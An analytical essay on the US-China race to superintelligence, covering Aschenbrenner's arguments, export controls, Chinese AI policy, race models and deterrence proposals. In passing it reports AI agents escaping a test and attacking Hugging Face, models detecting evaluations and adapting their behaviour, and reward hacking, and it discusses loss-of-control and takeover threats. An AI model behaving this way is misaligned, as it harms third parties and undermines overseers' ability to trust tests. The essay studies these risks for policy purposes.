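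Most of the alarm was about cost. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. That figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the chips, which would have cost tens of millions of dollars. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation.

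R1 supports Aschenbrenner's conclusion that China could compete, though DeepSeek seems to have done so in a different way than he described. It used American chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just within the 2022 export rules. No public evidence shows that it stole OpenAI's algorithms, but OpenAI accused it of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists distillation and the theft of weights among the reasons that a leader may never get far ahead. The leader has to fund the discoveries, while a follower can learn from the leader's product. If this is right, even a well-funded American project would struggle to keep a long lead unless it also stopped selling its models.

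Aschenbrenner's argument about Huawei looked weaker. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. In June Jeffrey Kessler, who ran American export controls, had told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler had an interest in saying that the controls worked, but the DeepSeek report also suggests that Huawei was behind Nvidia. Aschenbrenner had given China "a few years" to reach large-scale production, so his forecast could still come true.

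### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months, and no Chinese model had ever taken the lead. By September the best freely downloadable models were Chinese. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026). The highest American score that month was 58. Such scores may make trailing models look closer to the leader than they are, since a company can train its models to do well on known benchmarks or distil them from the leading model's answers.

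Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of months might decide an intelligence explosion, so on his theory seven months could be decisive. But on his theory chips matter as well as the scores, because the country with the most chips could run the most automated researchers, whichever company had the better model. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify worldwide, and China about 15%.

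Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and American policy on Chinese access to chips has changed repeatedly. Washington banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, but in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give companies based in China, or in some 20 other countries, more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. That is roughly a third of the number of chips that DeepSeek reported using for V3, so a Chinese company that stayed under the limit would need almost three times as long for a training run of that size.

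The rule closes a years-old gap. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard, the Commerce Department had not enforced an earlier rule, and billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* also reports an alleged scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers into China through intermediaries. Estimates of China's computing power may therefore be too low. Both reports also show how much Chinese companies still wanted American chips two and a half years after Aschenbrenner wrote that 7 nanometres would be enough.

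China was a close follower in 2026 and plainly able to compete. It had not shown that it could lead without American hardware.

### What the Chinese government asked for

Beijing has long treated AI as a priority. Its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 was one of several, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held a study session on AI in October 2018. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists the national initiatives from 2015 onwards and finds that they began with developing industry and gradually expanded to the other parts of the AI value chain.

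Later documents also emphasise the use of AI. Xi Jinping chaired another Politburo session on AI in April 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a translation of the session's official title, which calls for self-reliance, a strong orientation towards applications, and orderly development. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the detailed plan for the "AI Plus" initiative, which covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets do not require models to reach any particular level of ability.

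Beijing's chip policy is better evidence of whether it was racing to build AGI than its published documents. In August and September 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed them to have, partly to create demand for domestic ones. A government that believed AGI was two or three years away, and that the first country to reach it would dominate the world, would want every chip it could get. Beijing instead accepted slower progress to become less dependent on a foreign supplier, though the chips on offer were not Nvidia's best, so it gave up less by discouraging their purchase.

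Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has explained why a government might prefer wide use to a breakthrough. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that countries have overtaken their rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology across the economy, more than by inventing it first. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the American economy pulled ahead. Ding credits the large numbers of mechanical engineers trained in the United States, who carried standardised machine production from one industry to the next. He has also argued that China is much better at producing research than at getting ordinary firms to adopt it, which would make AI Plus an attempt to fix a known weakness.

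*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, found that the Chinese Communist Party tightens its control of AI when it feels confident about its technology and economy, and loosens it when it feels weak. DeepSeek had made the party more confident about technology, but the economy was still struggling, so the party had reasons both to tighten and to loosen control. This account leaves room for a sudden change of course. It does not fit a government that had already settled on a race, because such a government would not let censorship rules slow its companies whenever it felt secure.

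Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent years in China, and Paul Triolo, a consultant and former American government analyst, argued against racing in "There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race", published in MIT Technology Review in January 2025. They said export controls were encouraging China to build its own supply chain and making cooperation on safety harder. Both have worked with technology companies that do business in China, so they too have an interest in the debate, but the evidence supports their claim about self-reliance.

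"The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, found no sign of a Chinese race to superintelligence in the country's public rhetoric, investment or concentration of resources. He concluded that the story of such a race came almost entirely from people connected with the United States. His article for The Wire China, "China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are", contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He and his co-authors have also traced how technology companies promoted the race through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, work summarised in Transformer's "How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race". The companies' interest in the claim is a good reason to check it, but doesn't make it false.

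Later academic papers repeat Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding, but they add less support than they seem to. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Two of them also wrote *Against racing to AGI* the year before, and both papers rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh for their account of China.

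Speeches would not reveal a secret programme, but an AGI project on Aschenbrenner's scale would be much harder to hide than the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos was. It would need a large share of China's scarce chips and several hundred of its best-known researchers, and the companies that lost them would release fewer or worse models. In September 2026 Chinese companies were still competing with each other and releasing the weights of their best models for free.

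### Evidence that China might race

Chinese companies say they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal and that its problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in February 2025 that AGI was its main objective. That September he said AGI was only a beginning and the final aim was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. These statements are as much evidence of a race as American companies' statements are.

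In April 2023 China's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as chatbots, and the Politburo was meeting five months after the release of ChatGPT. Several cities, including Beijing, soon published plans to support it. *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), by William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at CSET, had identified 30 Chinese institutions working on some aspect of general AI, some of which were studying brain-inspired computing and brain-computer interfaces. If one of those fields leads to AGI, counting the chips in Chinese data centres would be a poor way to detect a race.

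China has its own version of the Manhattan Project proposal. In March 2023 Zhu Song-Chun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, urged the government to treat AGI as a modern "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. Zhu belongs to a national advisory body whose proposals, like the Commission's, are not binding. He spoke more than a year before Aschenbrenner published, so the 2024 American calls for a race can't have prompted him. AI Plus, which came two years after his proposal, does not look like the programme he asked for.

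Public money is also going into the industry. Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years through loans, bonds, insurance and investment, and the government set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan at about the same time. Analysts at Bank of America expected China's capital spending on AI in 2025 to reach as much as $98 billion, with more than half coming from the government. The state's share was much higher than in the United States. The total was still less than a quarter of what the four largest American technology companies spent that year, though not all of their spending went on AI. Most of the Chinese state's spending was on data centres, power and chips, which would be useful for both AI Plus and an AGI project.

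China's armed forces are also interested in AI. The country's 2019 defence white paper described a shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, and in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the military had built a tool on Meta's freely available Llama model. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of dozens of Chinese journal articles by Sam Bresnick of CSET, found defence experts worrying about poor data, weak sensors and systems that commanders could not trust. These are the concerns of an army that wants better targeting and faster decisions, and they are little evidence either way about whether China was racing to build AGI.

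Some evidence since 2024 points more towards a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum listed three signs that no AGI race was under way in mid-2025: governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved freely between countries, and companies published the weights of many leading models. The second sign was already doubtful, since Reuters had reported that China was telling its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The third is the most reliable, because no state gives away a weapon it believes to be decisive. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing weights, or made them pool their chips, that would be strong evidence that its aims had changed.

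Other forecasters expect China to join the race. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined that China's leaders would become convinced of AGI's importance in mid-2026, merge the country's leading AI researchers into one state-directed group, and move its new chips to a guarded site beside a nuclear power station. Mid-2026 passed with no public sign of this, but the scenario's dates were rough guesses, and its account of American progress, in which AI did much of the coding at the leading company, was fairly accurate.

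Aschenbrenner did not claim to know that China was racing. He wrote "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", and he twice used "if and when" about the party deciding to compete for AGI. He argued that the United States should plan on the assumption of "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort", because a party with China's record would be too dangerous to trust if the assumption turned out to be right. This argument is compatible with everything the China specialists found. The Commission's Jacob Helberg went further and told Reuters that China was already racing, but public evidence did not support this claim.

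### Whether an American project would change the answer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that planning for the worst could do harm because China's decision whether to race is not fixed. When one country races, its rival has more reason to fear falling behind and less reason to believe that mutual restraint is possible. A project that the United States starts because it fears a Chinese race could therefore cause one, and the race would then seem to confirm the fear. They leave open what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, but argue that nobody can be certain of this.

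Aschenbrenner argued that China would pursue AGI without prompting from the United States. He expected automated programmers, trillion-dollar clusters and companies worth $10 trillion to convince both governments to act at about the same time. If so, an American project would bring forward China's decision by a few months at most, and the project would still be worthwhile if it also secured the laboratories.

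In the two years after his essay, American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, their chief executives often talked about superintelligence, and the White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Beijing responded a month later with AI Plus. This is partial evidence against the idea that spectacular progress in American AI would by itself push China into a race. It also suggests that talk of a race has less effect than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear. Nobody has tested the effect of a government project, which Beijing would probably interpret very differently from a company's spending or a president's slogans. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington kept loosening its limits on chip sales in these years, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do.

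The secrecy of the original Manhattan Project helped alert the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start work on one too. Soviet spies were also reporting the Allied work, and a small programme began within a year. It became a crash effort after Hiroshima. If American AI companies merged and went silent, Chinese officials would work out why without such a warning.

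### The race against a German bomb

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb thought, with good reason, that they were racing Germany. German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin at the end of 1938, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had occupied. Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had stayed in Germany.

Germany had largely given up by the time the American effort was fully under way. In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and handed the research to civilians. Heisenberg's group never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Fermi's team in Chicago did in December 1942. The Allies confirmed this only in November 1944, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured the papers of one of Heisenberg's colleagues in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat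 left Los Alamos soon after he learned that there was no German bomb, but nearly everyone else stayed.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Manhattan Project scientists later blamed inaccurate assessments of German progress, and that American estimates of Chinese AI have also been too high in the past. She proposes that any government AGI project include a permanent division to track rivals' progress, and that the project's leaders be able to give up the goal of building AGI quickly. Such a division would have helped in 1944, but it would have made less difference in 1941, when the Allies had almost no information and an unopposed German bomb would have been a catastrophe. Starting the Manhattan Project was reasonable on the evidence then available, but few people at Los Alamos seem to have made a separate decision about whether to continue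 once the original reason had gone.

The comparison between Germany and China is only partly right. Germany had the motive but not the industrial capacity, while China in 2026 has much of the capacity but, as far as public evidence shows, has not adopted the goal. An American official who took comfort from the German case would also be making a mistake, because a government can change its goal in a single meeting, while capacity takes years to build. The sensible course is to keep checking, which is easier now than in 1942 because American researchers can download Chinese models and test them within hours of their release.

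### How Beijing responded

For years, China's foreign ministry has dismissed the Commission's reports as biased. Senior Chinese officials responded to the idea of an AI race in more general terms. Two months after the Commission proposed its programme, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos against "reckless competition among countries" in AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang said that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation to govern it. A year later in Shanghai, Xi said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to the Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

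These statements suit a country that is behind. A follower gains from sharing and from rules that slow the leader, and free Chinese models win customers in countries that can't afford American ones. The statements are weak evidence that Beijing would hold back if it were ahead. But they show that it sees some advantage in not appearing to race, an advantage that an openly declared American project would weaken.

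### The dialogue agreed in September 2026

Three days before the Commission published its proposal, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the only substantial agreement on AI between the two countries when the calls for a national project appeared. They reached a wider one in 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face that summer showed both governments what an AI incident might look like.

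The subject first came up in trade talks, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. When Xi visited Washington later that week, he and Trump agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the next exchange by November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had decided to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026).

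Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, explained the purpose of the channel on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. He wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". The channel could help if an American agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because Beijing might otherwise take it for a deliberate attack. Its value will depend on whether either side will admit to an embarrassing failure while it is still happening.

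Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons. But the Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

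Neither government has agreed to slow down. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed and would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The new rule on overseas data centres had come out three days earlier, and Bessent said the restrictions on chip sales would continue.

Aschenbrenner had called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He reasoned that two governments worried enough about superintelligence to take its risks seriously would also be worried enough to race for it, and that either could break out of a deal too easily. The dialogue weakens his claim about racing, because both governments have begun to discuss the risks while China's policy still concentrates on adoption. His claim about breaking out of a deal remains untested, because the two countries have not yet agreed to any limits.

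## Whether racing would make superintelligence safer

Aschenbrenner wanted a large American lead for safety as well as for military power. He thought a country far enough ahead could slow down without losing its lead, and that this was the safest way for anyone to reach superintelligence. Several safety researchers have answered that racing would use up the extra time it was meant to provide.

### The case for a lead

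In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that, judging by history, the greatest existential danger from AGI was that it would help people invent new means of mass killing. His example was North Korea, which the American government believes has a national biological weapons programme but only a limited ability to engineer living things. He argued that millions of AI scientists could remove that limit. He also expected "extreme safety risks" during the intelligence explosion.

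Aschenbrenner thought that with a two-year lead, the United States could use part of it for safety, which he called "cashing in" the lead. It could stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe, or move a large fraction of its chips to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend. With a two-month lead, he thought, it would have "no margin at all for safety", and fear of China would drive it through the explosion at full speed.

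Aschenbrenner did not think a treaty could provide the time instead. Arms control lasts when countries gain little by cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union still had thousands of warheads each after the cuts they negotiated in the 1980s, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. In a world with no nuclear weapons, the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would create a similar danger. If a lead of months is decisive, a country could sign a treaty, start a secret crash programme and gain that lead before the others reacted. He called this "breakout".

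He cited the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a case in which disarmament during rapid technical change made things less stable. The treaty held back battleship building for more than a decade and collapsed only after Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. A pause that long would far exceed the one he hoped to gain from a lead.

Aschenbrenner wanted to wait until the United States was clearly going to win before offering China his deal, which was modelled on Atoms for Peace and included a promise of non-interference. He expected China to accept because it would know that it had lost. He hoped the offer would also prevent a last desperate attack on American data centres.

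Washington would be making its promise just as its rival learned that it had lost, when the rival would have most reason to attack and least reason to trust a promise. It would be promising not to interfere with a government that it could soon overthrow easily. When Eisenhower offered Atoms for Peace in 1953, the Soviet Union had its own bombs and did not have to rely on American goodwill.

### An illustration with assumed numbers

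The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a national project would reach superintelligence in month 36 without extra safety work, and that the safety work takes six months. If China would get there in month 60, the project has a 24-month lead. It can do the safety work, finish in month 42 and still be 18 months ahead. If China would get there in month 38, the lead is only two months, and doing the safety work would put the project four months behind.

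This supports Aschenbrenner's argument but treats the lead as fixed, and the project itself might change it. Suppose that without a project, American companies would reach superintelligence in month 48 and China in month 60. The project moves the American date up to month 36. It also alarms the Chinese government, which pools the country's chips and researchers and works 1.5 times as fast. China then finishes in month 40, and the American lead shrinks from 12 months to four. Alternatively, China does not speed up, but its spies copy the project's best model in month 30. China needs two months to get the model running and then matches the project's pace, so the lead shrinks to two months.

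| Assumed case | US arrives (month) | China arrives (month) | Lead (months) | Lead after six months of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies only, China does not speed up | 48 | 60 | 12 | 6 |
| Project, China does not speed up | 36 | 60 | 24 | 18 |
| Project, China works 1.5 times as fast | 36 | 40 | 4 | −2 |
| Project, China copies the model in month 30 | 36 | 38 | 2 | −4 |

In this example the project lengthens the lead only if it speeds China up by less than a quarter, because 60 ÷ 1.25 is 48. The threshold changes with the numbers, but the project always lengthens the lead only if it brings the American date forward by more months than the Chinese date.

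Aschenbrenner would say that China is going to speed up anyway, and that the table is too favorable to the companies because spies could steal from them more easily than from a guarded project. The theft argument is good, but it only supports protecting the laboratories, not speeding them up.

The example also assumes that six months of safety work is enough, and that someone could tell whether it was. Epoch AI estimated the average gap between American and Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, which would leave one month to spare. A country that used part of its lead on safety would also have less time left to build its robot factories.

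### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a simple mathematical model of the relation between a lead and safety more than ten years before Aschenbrenner's essays. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

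A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e). It will therefore accept defeat as long as:

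s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, and will skip any precautions beyond that. With e = 1, a gap of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5, while a gap of 0.05 allows only 0.05 and makes a disaster 95% likely. This matches Aschenbrenner's claim that a two-year lead is much safer than a two-month one.

But the formula also includes enmity, e, and if e doubles, the leader needs twice the gap to be equally safe. A project that increased the gap by half while doubling e from 0.5 to 1 would reduce the leader's safety by a quarter. Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival was at stake in the race, which is close to saying that e is 1.

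Averaged over all possible gaps, with e = 1 and μ = 1, the formulas give a two-thirds chance of disaster for two teams and five-sixths for five. Halving enmity lowers the two-team chance to about 42%. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. If neither of two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster at e = 1 is one half. In this model, spying and publishing test scores therefore add to the danger, but the result applies to teams that are still racing, not to states that have agreed to stop. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects.

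The model is too simple for these percentages to serve as forecasts. It assigns each team's capability at random, so it can't show a project provoking its rival, and it gives the teams no way to sign a treaty. It also assumes that the leader knows exactly how likely a disaster is and gains nothing from one, so the leader always uses its lead for safety. Real governments may not believe in the danger, and would then have no reason to use a lead to prevent a disaster. Rendall and colleagues raise this possibility against Aschenbrenner, noting that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

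### Whether anyone could control the winner's system

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. On 13 October 2024 he published *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Dario Amodei's proposal that a coalition of democracies take the lead in AI. Tegmark called the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and wrote that if the United States raced China to AGI, "the only winners will be machines".

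He argued that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If that is still true when the race ends, it hardly matters which country wins, because neither government would control the result. When the Commission proposed its Manhattan Project for AGI the following month, he made the same objection, saying that AGI could set off an intelligence explosion and that nobody had a reliable way to give it human goals. He therefore considered AGI a threat to American security and thought the Commission was wrong to present it as an asset.

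Tegmark proposed that countries instead build "tool AI", systems that do particular jobs under human control. Each government would set safety standards for its own companies. He thought China would do this out of self-interest, because the Communist Party does not want to lose power to a machine.

Supporters of a lead can agree that nobody knows how to control superintelligence today and argue that the leading country therefore needs time. They can also hope to build a powerful system in a sealed laboratory and test it before release. If it proved dangerous, the evidence might persuade other governments to sign a treaty they would reject now. Tegmark later described the AI safety community as splitting into two camps, one of which argues that superintelligence is inevitable and that its own side had better build it.

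The plan to test first has become harder to defend. Rendall and colleagues point out that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes adapt their behaviour. Models also knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training. Better engineering might have kept OpenAI's agents from escaping their test and attacking Hugging Face, but it would be rash to assume that engineering could contain a system much cleverer than its overseers.

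The probability of a loss of control is still very uncertain. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems threaten human survival or that they don't. Tegmark's conclusion does not require certainty, because even a one-in-ten chance of losing control would make a race that cut safety work short a terrible gamble, unless losing to China were nearly as bad.

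### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, and Gideon Futerman of Oxford argue that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence seem necessary also imply that it would be disastrous. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves.

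If China understood that an American project was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might decide that a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about advanced AI in which countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

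They see only three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would not need to. The project might stay secret, but it would use too much power and too many chips to hide. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be close, leaving no time for safety work. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because China keeps up if its spies can steal from the project and has more reason to attack if they can't.

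Loss of control is also more likely if superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, other countries would follow and none would get far enough ahead to dominate. A decisive lead therefore probably requires very fast improvement, which leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Losing control would also do more harm, because a system that can defeat every army on Earth could defeat its owner's army too.

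Even a project that avoided war and kept control of its AI would give a few Americans the same advantage over their own country. Aschenbrenner warned that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would never have to fear a coup or a popular revolt. Katzke and Futerman apply the same reasoning to whoever runs the American project. Unlike human soldiers, who can refuse an illegal order, a system built to obey its operators would carry it out. A race makes this danger harder to deal with because the speed and secrecy it requires leave little room for public oversight.

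Aschenbrenner's supporters can object that the argument about war treats governments as either fully aware of superintelligence's importance or unaware of it. A government might think superintelligence is 10% likely to be decisive, which would justify spending billions of dollars but not risking a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose a race, have similar doubts. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless they see concrete evidence, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking another nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

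They think an attack would be much more likely if the leader's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to be able to pause for six months at that point. The pause would make the system safer, but it would also give a rival that could see it was losing six more months to act.

The argument about control is stronger, though it applies to any fast intelligence explosion, whoever starts it. If one is coming anyway, it is probably better for a cautious country to be well ahead. Katzke and Futerman therefore have to show that states can prevent the explosion, and they turn next to whether states can cooperate.

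### What the winner would gain

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the same assumptions but later question whether the winner would dominate anyone. If AI systems improve through a long series of levels, dominance may require a large lead, such as a system at level 30 against a rival's at level 15. Supporters of a race often write as if, once a system reaches a certain level, being one level ahead is enough. A leader whose models others can steal or distil may never build a large lead.

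The winner would still face most of the dangers. Besides loss of control and preventive war, they list misuse of obedient AI, a chain of disruptions that societies can't absorb, and a slow transfer of power to machines as governments and companies come to rely on them. Alignment would remove only the danger of losing control. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build, and faster AI research does little to speed that up.

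Supporters of racing reply that slowing down would not help even with alignment, because researchers need the most capable models both to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that much safety research consists of finding out whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a country that can't stop when it finds that one is. A race also shortens the time for research on each generation of models. If it doubles the pace of development, every generation is at the frontier for half as long. Aschenbrenner could say that only a country two years ahead is able to stop, which is true, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone will have a two-year lead.

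They show how their argument builds up in a series of payoff tables. The numbers are one country's payoffs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only their order matters:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about the gains from winning | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
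| With the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The last row is a trust dilemma, in which holding back is better if the other country is likely enough to do the same (with these payoffs, a probability above one third).

The third row supports restraint less than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. Racing is now only as good as restraint if the other country holds back, but it is better if the other country races, so a cautious government would still race. Only the last step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, changes this. They justify that step by the benefits of deterrence and cooperation, so their conclusion depends on whether countries can really stop each other from racing.

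### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that countries rely on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine of nuclear deterrence.

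Under MAIM, any country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to stop it. Rivals would start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Each government would know this and hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that such threats would cost less than a race and be less likely to fail. They also thought MAIM already described the great powers' situation, since an AI project is fairly easy to damage.

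They rejected a Manhattan Project because it assumes that China would wait quietly while the United States built a system that would either dominate China or escape control and endanger everyone. China would have good reason to prevent either outcome. The project could not be kept secret, because satellites can see large data centres and spies can recruit the staff. The Harrises' visit to a data centre suggests that sabotage could be cheap. Moving most of the country's best chips to a few secure sites would also give an attacker fewer targets to find.

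Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and feared that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a government that actually preferred disaster to a rival's victory would have an enmity above 1, a case they did not analyze.

Other researchers doubt that MAIM would work, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who titled their reply "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes a bid for domination. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can't count AI capability as they count planes and missiles, and that the tests that measure it are often wrong. A country might attack a project that was years from superintelligence, or wait until it was too late.

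Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find three further problems. First, sabotage can slow work in large data centres, but researchers could still find better algorithms and eventually train dangerous models on smaller clusters, so deterrence would be temporary. Second, cyberattacks have seldom done severe, well-aimed damage, even in wars between countries with skilled hackers, and a project that used its own AI to repair its software could become very hard to hack. Rivals could then stop it only with missiles, and a mistake about what was happening in a data centre could start a nuclear crisis. Third, each side would want AI systems that were good at defeating the other, which might make those systems more inclined to seek power.

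But a race carries the danger of nuclear escalation too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't tell which would be worse. Even a temporary delay could be useful if governments used it to agree on rules. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can also reply that countries will be able to sabotage each other's data centres whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as policy. A national project would have to plan for attacks in either case. Aschenbrenner expected attacks but did not explain how the project would survive them.

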